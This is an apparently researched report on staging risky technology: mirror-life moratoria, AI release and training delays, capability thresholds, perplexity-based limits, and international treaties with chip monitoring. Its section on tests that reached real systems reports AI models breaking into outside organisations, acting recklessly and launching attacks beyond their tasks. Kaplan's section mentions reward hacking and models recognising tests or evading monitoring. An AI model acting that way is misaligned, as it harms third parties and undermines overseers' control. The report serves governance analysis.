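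The US National Academies held their workshop in Washington in late September 2025 and did not try to reach a consensus. Participants disagreed about how mirror cells would fare in nature. Some wanted clearly defined stopping points, while one thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

International bodies took more definite positions. Charo told the workshop that a draft report by UNESCO's bioethics committee already called for a precautionary global moratorium, but that nothing existed to enforce one. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting on 28 and 29 September 2026 to develop recommendations.

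The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit, organised much of this activity. Some of the scientists who raised the alarm helped to found it, and eleven of the *Science* paper's authors formed its advisory committee. The fund requested the National Academies workshop and, with an NIH institute, supported another in Washington that October, which Gillum and Daemmrich discuss in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. Philanthropic interest began earlier. According to Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research, including work on mirror life, in 2019. The same year, the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a project to build mirror cells.

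This concentration makes the number of meetings a poor measure of independent agreement, though it does not make the warnings wrong. The National Academies proceedings are a more useful check because they also record the doubts.

No binding worldwide prohibition exists. The closest thing to a binding rule is the U.S. Government's July 2026 ban on funding dangerous biological research, which explicitly covers creating mirror organisms. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules. The policy does not name a mirror ribosome or any other precursor, and it generally does not restrict purely computational work. According to the policy, stopping such research at every American institution, whoever pays for it, would take a new law. In Britain, the main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse, according to The Biologist's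 *Danger in the mirror*.

### Doubts about the danger and about the warning

Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Andrew Ellington, a biochemist, thinks mirror bacteria would be at a severe disadvantage competing with natural ones and questions the value of raising the alarm so early. The British experts said a mismatch in handedness might also stop mirror bacteria from harming a host in some of the usual ways. They thought some existing antibiotics could treat an infection, and WHO agrees that a few might work. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reports that Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, told *Nature* that "we should not restrict research too early".

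Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food, but think that freedom from predators might make up for it. Nobody has measured either effect in a mirror organism. Experiments with mirror molecules could narrow the disagreement about immunity, but would reveal much less about competition in soil or seawater. The critics therefore have good reason to doubt the worst predictions, but have not shown that creating the bacteria would be safe. Their case against broad limits on precursors is stronger, though one critic, Ellington, suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

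Other critics worry that publicity will give someone the idea of creating mirror bacteria. Like Szilard, the *Science* group had to give its reasons to persuade others, so it published them, including an analysis of whether mirror bacteria were feasible. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that George Church, one of the signatories, has considered what a mischievous person could do with published work.

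The RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that a government might pursue mirror life if it believed it could control the result as a weapon. It advises American officials to avoid statements that might start a competition, to promise never to develop mirror life even if they suspect others of doing so, and to work openly with China. It argues that secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are already spread around the world.

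Openness helped persuade researchers who had not seen the danger. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, a University of Minnesota biologist recalls working on one part of the problem without the training to consider its effects on ecosystems or medicine, and says it was lucky that others raised the concern in time. A private warning might have reached the few laboratories then working on mirror cells, but not the funders and future researchers who would also have to hold back. Any harm from the publicity is harder to judge, because a group that took up the idea would have no reason to announce it.

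## Staged release and delayed training at AI companies

The scientists who oppose creating mirror bacteria want work to stop before anyone makes them. AI companies usually build a new model, test it, and then decide who may use it and with what safeguards. In 2026, two of the largest also delayed or paused training, and one limited how it would use its newest models in its own research.

### GPT-2

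In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months. The first had 124 million weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

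Between stages, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the next largest version. OpenAI released the full model after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had weak control over this sequence. Anyone could download and copy the weights, so each step was irreversible. In August, two recent Brown University graduates used OpenAI's published description to build and release their own model the same size as the full GPT-2. In the last stage of its plan, OpenAI was therefore withholding only its own version. GPT-2 did little harm, so the episode was useful practice but did not test whether staged release could contain a dangerous model.

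In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. A company that does this can later add filters or withdraw the model, as long as nobody steals the weights.

### What a capability threshold triggers

In 2023, companies began to state in advance what they would do if a future model reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

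OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds for biological weapons, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*. A model reaches the lower threshold, which OpenAI calls High, if it can substantially help a novice, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon. It reaches the higher one, which OpenAI calls Critical, if it can substantially help experts to develop new threats, such as a germ that could cause a pandemic.

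OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, also has thresholds for hacking and for AI that improves itself. A new model goes through five steps.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Testing | Staff run automated tests of the model's dangerous abilities, and experts look more closely where necessary |
| Classification | An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the results and judges whether the model has reached High or Critical |
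| Safeguards | If it has, staff set out the planned protections and the evidence that they work |
| Recommendation | The group advises whether the protections reduce the risk enough |
| Decision | OpenAI's leaders decide whether to go ahead, and a committee of the board oversees them |

If tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a known virus, OpenAI would classify the model as High and could not release it without adequate safeguards. The company might train the model to refuse such requests, run a second system that blocks dangerous answers, and protect the weights better against theft. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, so reaching that threshold can halt training as well as release.

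OpenAI makes all these decisions itself. The framework also allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change. One company's decision to release a model before putting adequate safeguards in place could therefore lead another to lower its own requirements.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends such commitments as first drafts. He concedes that they are often vague and thinly justified, but argues that rigorous research on AI risk could take decades to mature, and that companies can meanwhile try out a rule, find its faults and revise it. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions.

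Frequent revision helps only if it improves the rules. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was applying the protections for its third safety level, because it could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached the lower biological threshold. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that about a week earlier the company had narrowed that level's requirements, so that its security no longer had to prevent theft of the model's weights by employees with any access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt was not sure it was, because outsiders did not know how many employees could get such access. NIH, by contrast, had to publish proposed changes to its recombinant DNA rules in advance.

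Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped the promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. The company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

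Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. By giving Mythos to defenders first, Anthropic applied differential technology development within a single product. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei treated Mythos as proof that AI now poses serious risks to computer security. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found partial support for this claim. It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

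It is hard to tell how much protection the head start provided. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considers this typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Organisations with fewer engineers probably need much longer than a few months to fix their systems.

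According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had also probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company can protect defenders this way only until a rival releases an equally capable model that attackers can use.

### Tests that reached real systems

Companies need to test a model's hacking skills before they decide whether to release it, and they run these tests on computers that are supposed to be isolated. The isolation failed in several cases in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures by date.

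On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. In August Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test run by a security firm, because a misconfiguration had given the model internet access. In September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

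By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions.

The people running these tests mistakenly thought the targets were imitations, so they had less reason to watch for real damage. In the SARS infection in Singapore, a student similarly did not know what was in his samples. Drexler's sealed laboratory would not have helped, because it lets information out, and an AI model can do harm through information alone.

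The 141,000 runs reached three organisations, or about one per 47,000 runs. If each run carried that risk independently, another 100,000 runs would have an 88% chance of reaching at least one more organisation. The true figure could be much lower now that companies know about the problem, or higher for more capable models. The runs also aren't independent, since one wrong setting can affect many of them.

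These failures complicate the use of capability thresholds, because a company has to isolate a model securely before tests show how dangerous it is. Testers could reduce the risk of isolation failing by starting with less capable versions of the model and checking the isolation separately before each larger test.

In July, OpenAI announced that one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, a related failure that involved more than a wrong setting. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week earlier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) launching attacks that went beyond what they had been asked to do. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

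### A delay of six weeks

The Hugging Face attack was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September 2026 for his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The other was that companies increasingly use AI to develop new AI systems, which might make progress much faster. He wanted outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, common standards among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement with other governments. He thought an extra year or two spent making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk.

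Many employees of leading AI companies had already asked for a way to slow down together. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces a July letter that 1,224 of them signed. They wrote that competition discourages any single company from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

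On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

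According to Mathur, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal. Before adopting a significant new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make a model harder to monitor.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During this period, its researchers may use the model for work on alignment and security, but not to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days at first. A longer wait would give people more time to find faults in a model before they use it to help design the next one.

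Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

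There is some evidence that the delay is real. In October, Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in a securities filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. That month it also gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees', so they may be able to check the dates. However, Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also doubts that mandatory audits and risk reports would restrain a company determined to comply only on paper.

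### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay applies to one training run while Anthropic's other research continues, so the run can use whatever the researchers discover before it starts in January.

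The waiting period does more because it applies to every new frontier model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Company staff would have good reason to argue that a small improvement did not count as a new model.

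Amodei considers six weeks substantial. By his account, leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. He and Lifland may both be right, because his figures concern how much of its lead Anthropic loses, while Lifland's figures concern how long the delay postpones the danger. In that case, the delay sets the company back substantially but postpones the danger very little. It could still be worthwhile if it prevents theft of the weights, which the AI Futures estimate does not measure.

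Lifland would go much further and have companies pause AI research soon while governments negotiate, because he does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence within a year or two. He also prefers capping the computing power used for AI research over blocking models that cross a capability threshold. Threshold rules require someone to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes about that. Inspectors could check a cap on computing without having to judge the safeguards.

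### Limits based on predicting text

OpenAI proposed a different limit. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

At each point in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Better predictions lower both numbers. For example, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

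The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the losses at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The middle column of the table below converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
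| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of reasoning step by step |
| Below 0.80 | above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Expects new abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a reason to pause and examine the models before each new level, but it also means that the companies would have to choose a limit without knowing which abilities would appear just beyond it. He wants to agree on a limit soon, because he thinks AI could help produce rapid advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

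OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned this into two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which can move as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that before passing a threshold, a company should show that it has sufficient safeguards, which for the first threshold should mean showing that people can still monitor the model. They added that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards.

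The proposal is a stage gate that lacks its main conditions. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

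### Kaplan's objections

Four days after Altman and Brockman, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it measures only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This can greatly improve the model's abilities without changing the measured loss.

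IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

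Kaplan also fears that companies might respond to a limit on pretraining by manipulating the measure or relying more heavily on reinforcement learning. If the rewards in reinforcement learning are flawed, a model may learn to chase a high score instead of doing what people want, so the limit could encourage the more dangerous kind of progress. As partial support, Anthropic's larger recent models showed less misalignment on automated tests than its smaller ones. Kaplan concedes that this evidence is hard to interpret because more capable models are also better at recognising tests.

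Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the ratio would hold exactly, especially once a limit gave companies more reason to improve the other stages of training.

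Kaplan's objections are a strong argument against relying on the measure alone, but Pachocki and Altman did not propose that. The objections do not show that the measure is useless, because halving the speed would still gain far more time than a six-week delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures, though it is hard to compare between companies because the result depends on which text a company uses and how it divides the text into tokens.

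Kaplan would combine several checks. Companies would measure a model's abilities once all its training is finished, test directly whether it can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research. They would also let in outside auditors and wait before using a new model to develop its successor. These checks would be harder to game than a single number, but with so many of them, a company could more easily dispute whether it had reached a limit.

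### The case for a speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a mathematical argument for limits that change as evidence arrives. They distinguish learning by doing, which means using a technology on a larger scale and seeing what happens, from learning by waiting, in which understanding improves with time alone. Learning by doing can make a harmful technology irreversible, but waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

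In their model the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A company chooses its scale in each period and can never reduce it. A larger scale helps society if the technology is good and harms society if it is bad. The company agrees with society about which outcomes are better but is more willing to gamble, perhaps because it keeps most of the gains and suffers only part of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator.

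The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo study an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the company itself.

Their first theorem is that this limit gives society the best possible guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however much it likes risk. The proof starts with a company that knows only what the regulator knows. No rule can do better with that company than the regulator's own choice of scale, so no rule can guarantee more. The harder part is to show that other companies never make the average result worse. A company that stays below the cap has learned something discouraging or wants to keep the option of stopping. Because the company likes risk more than society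 does, society would also want it to hold back for that reason.

The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator will never later find a replacement that does at least as well against every kind of company and better against some. For example, a rule that also paid the company to expand up to the cap could give the same guarantee. But the payment might tempt a company to expand even after it had privately learned something discouraging, so the regulator would do better to drop the payment.

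An invented example shows where the benefit comes from. A technology has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad. Full-scale use brings a gain of 10 if it is good and irreversible harm of 60 if it is bad. Use at one tenth of the scale brings a tenth of the gain or harm. Delaying full-scale use by one stage discounts the gain or harm by 10%, to 9 or 54.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
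|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 | −4 |
| One tenth first, expanding only if it proves good | 0.8 × (1 + 9) − 0.2 × 6 | 6.8 |
| The same, but the small stage reveals only half of bad technologies | 0.8 × (1 + 9) − 0.2 × (6 + 0.5 × 54) | 1.4 |
| One tenth first, learning nothing, then full scale | 0.8 × (1 + 9) − 0.2 × (6 + 54) | −4 |
| Waiting one stage, which reveals the truth | 0.8 × 9 | 7.2 |

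Starting small turns an expected loss into a gain only because people learn from the small stage. If they learn nothing, it would be better not to start at all. The plan is worth starting only if it reveals at least 37% of bad technologies before expansion. Waiting is slightly better than a small trial if it reveals as much, because it avoids the trial's harm. If even a small release does the full harm, as a gene drive might, the expected value of starting small is again −4.

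The argument depends on the regulator being able to see the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. Kaplan's figures suggest that this would be difficult for AI. If the cap applied to pretraining loss, a company could stay within it while using reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable, and the cap would no longer provide the protection described in the theorems. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They show that their results still hold if people can make a bad technology safe over time, as long as wider use doesn't make this easier.

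They also judged in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause in training the largest AI models had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The break-ins disclosed from July onwards weaken the claim about harm. They also support the claim about learning, since companies learned about the faults by running the models.

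The model has only one company. Suppose the company in the example keeps all of the gain but suffers only a quarter of the harm. Going to full scale at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 to the company, although it is worth −4 to society. Starting small is worth more to the company, at 0.8 × (1 + 9) − 0.2 × 1.5 = 7.7, so it would start small without any rule. But if a rival would take half of the later gain while the company waited, starting small would be worth only 0.8 × (1 + 4.5) − 0.2 × 1.5 = 4.1, and the company would go straight to full scale. A speed limit could prevent this if it applied to the rival too.

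## Proposals to stage advanced AI by international agreement

A national limit on the pace of AI development would not bind foreign companies. Some researchers have therefore designed international agreements that would hold back the most capable AI everywhere, then allow it in stages. They disagree about whether anyone should keep developing it in the meantime.

Most of these proposals limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute generally makes a model more capable, and training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

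### One laboratory for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making a single international laboratory the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a suggested compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies, which supply computing to almost all AI developers, would have to block larger training runs, and member states would check one another's enforcement. AI for narrow tasks such as reading medical scans could continue everywhere.

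The laboratory would start with models about as capable as the largest then available, such as GPT-4, and look for designs whose limits researchers can predict. If it could prove such a model was safe, it would slowly build more capable ones. Otherwise it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Member states would first receive tools for particular scientific problems, and later general-purpose systems.

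Miotti and Wasil, in *Taking control* (2023), would let world leaders and AI experts decide when further work is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what would count as proof of safety or set a voting rule. This is a serious gap because such proof is their plan's main condition for moving to the next stage, and they concede that there is little evidence yet for safer designs.

A state that stayed out of the agreement, or joined and broke the rules, would lose access to AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. That would hurt most countries, but it would do less to stop one that could make its own chips.

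The laboratory would have no internet connection. Its scientists would work in separate groups, accept checks on their private lives, and risk prison if they leaked secrets. Even so, Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that information can be dangerous, which was also a problem for Drexler's sealed laboratory. If the laboratory found a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model, outsiders who learned it could make their largest models much more capable. The laboratory would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with member states, but the more it withheld, the less they could tell about what it was doing.

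### A halt before the institutions

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a plan that starts with a halt and ends with research on transformative AI. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass laws and create regulators to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its computing environment, and AI whose abilities have no known bounds. They would also keep AI below superhuman level at general tasks.

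In Phase 1, countries would build international institutions strong enough to keep these controls in place despite rivalry between governments and attempts to evade the rules. In Phase 2, once that system was stable, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to design AI that is safe from the start, so that people could develop transformative AI and keep control of it.

National governments would take the first step, and international institutions would take over later. The plan is most vulnerable to a state refusing at the beginning, before those institutions exist. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere,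 another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, Phase 0 could last 20 years only if Phase 1 followed very quickly.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles, and they call its specific limits best guesses. They measure groups of chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

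| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP but below these limits | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
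| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in a declared facility open to inspectors |
| Research on more efficient training or better AI chips | Controlled or forbidden |

Developers had already trained some models with more compute than the main limit allows. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

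The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. A technical body would run the system day to day. Its director could change the limits for thirty days in an emergency, but a longer change would need the Council's approval. Because the Council would decide by consensus, neither country could loosen the rules alone.

The Council's unanimity rule also weakens inspections. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Council called for an inspection of a suspicious site there, but either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. In 1946, Baruch had tried to rule out a similar veto over punishment. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the draft's veto by having both countries collect their own evidence from satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and by having members offer whistleblowers asylum.

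Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members, and might face sanctions. If credible evidence showed that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave on a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip factories. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce this against the United States or China without risking a war.

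Scher and colleagues also describe one possible path to the treaty and beyond it.

| Stage | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two countries promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and start tracking chips |
| 2 | They open secure channels, describe their most important systems to each other every year, and announce large training runs in advance |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them |
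| 4 | The treaty takes effect |
| 5 | Researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and concentrated power |
| 6 | The world puts these solutions into practice and develops superintelligence under continued supervision |

The step from stage 5 to stage 6 matters most. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and experts agree that their methods work. They also want strong protection against misuse and an internationally monitored project ready to proceed cautiously. They think this could take decades. Since amending the treaty would require the Council's agreement, either country could prolong the halt even if most experts thought it safe to end it.

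### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start with the factories. In 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML made a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominated the supply of the special memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could follow new chips from these factories to declared data centres. China was developing its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to monitor. Taiwan would find it hard to sign a treaty because of its disputed status, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

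Chips already in use are harder to track. Members would have to register every group above the 16-chip limit within 120 days, then update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly groups of different sizes could reach the main limit, and suggest when authorities should register each. The power figures below assume 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

| Number of H100s | Power used by the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
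|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | year 2 |

For most group sizes, authorities would register the chips at about the time an undeclared group could first finish a forbidden run. The smallest groups would get longer than the treaty's 120-day deadline.

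Large data centres need substations and transmission lines, and they give off heat that satellites can detect. Aluminium smelters use comparable power, so inspectors might visit them to make sure nobody had converted one into a data centre. But sixteen chips use only about as much power as a few electric kettles. Authorities would depend on sales records, informers and undercover operations against smugglers to find groups that small.

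Smuggling is a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If somebody gathered 1,000 of these chips, 1% of the lower estimate, at a hidden site, they could reach the limit in 12 days.

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing, because data centres would still run existing models. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so linking the chips with slow cables could prevent large training runs. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, and repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. Chips that securely reported their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expected the ideal versions to take two to five years to develop.

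The treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, which avoids Kaplan's main objection to limits based on pretraining loss. It does not count the compute used to run a finished model. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably could not do research well enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, companies were relying on AI for a growing share of their research. A treaty signed now might therefore also have to restrict what existing models work on, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

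### How a fixed limit erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table illustrates what would happen if this rate continued, though actual progress is uneven.

| Years after the limit is set | Effective training under a fixed limit | Limit needed to hold ability constant | Same reduction applied to the 16-chip rule |
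|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 of an H100 |

After three years, a developer who obeyed the fixed limit could do 27 times as much effective training as at the start. If regulators lowered the limits to compensate, even a single H100 would need monitoring by then. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

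Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. A similar discovery could cause nearly two years of the expected erosion at once.

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time. Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research that erodes it. Suppose this restriction slowed the annual growth in effective training possible under a fixed limit from threefold to 1.2-fold (a figure invented for illustration). After three years, the limit would permit only 1.7 times as much effective training as at the start (1.2³).

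A research ban is harder to verify than a chip register. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice when they changed jobs. But a few people with ordinary computers could look for an entirely new method without attracting attention.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

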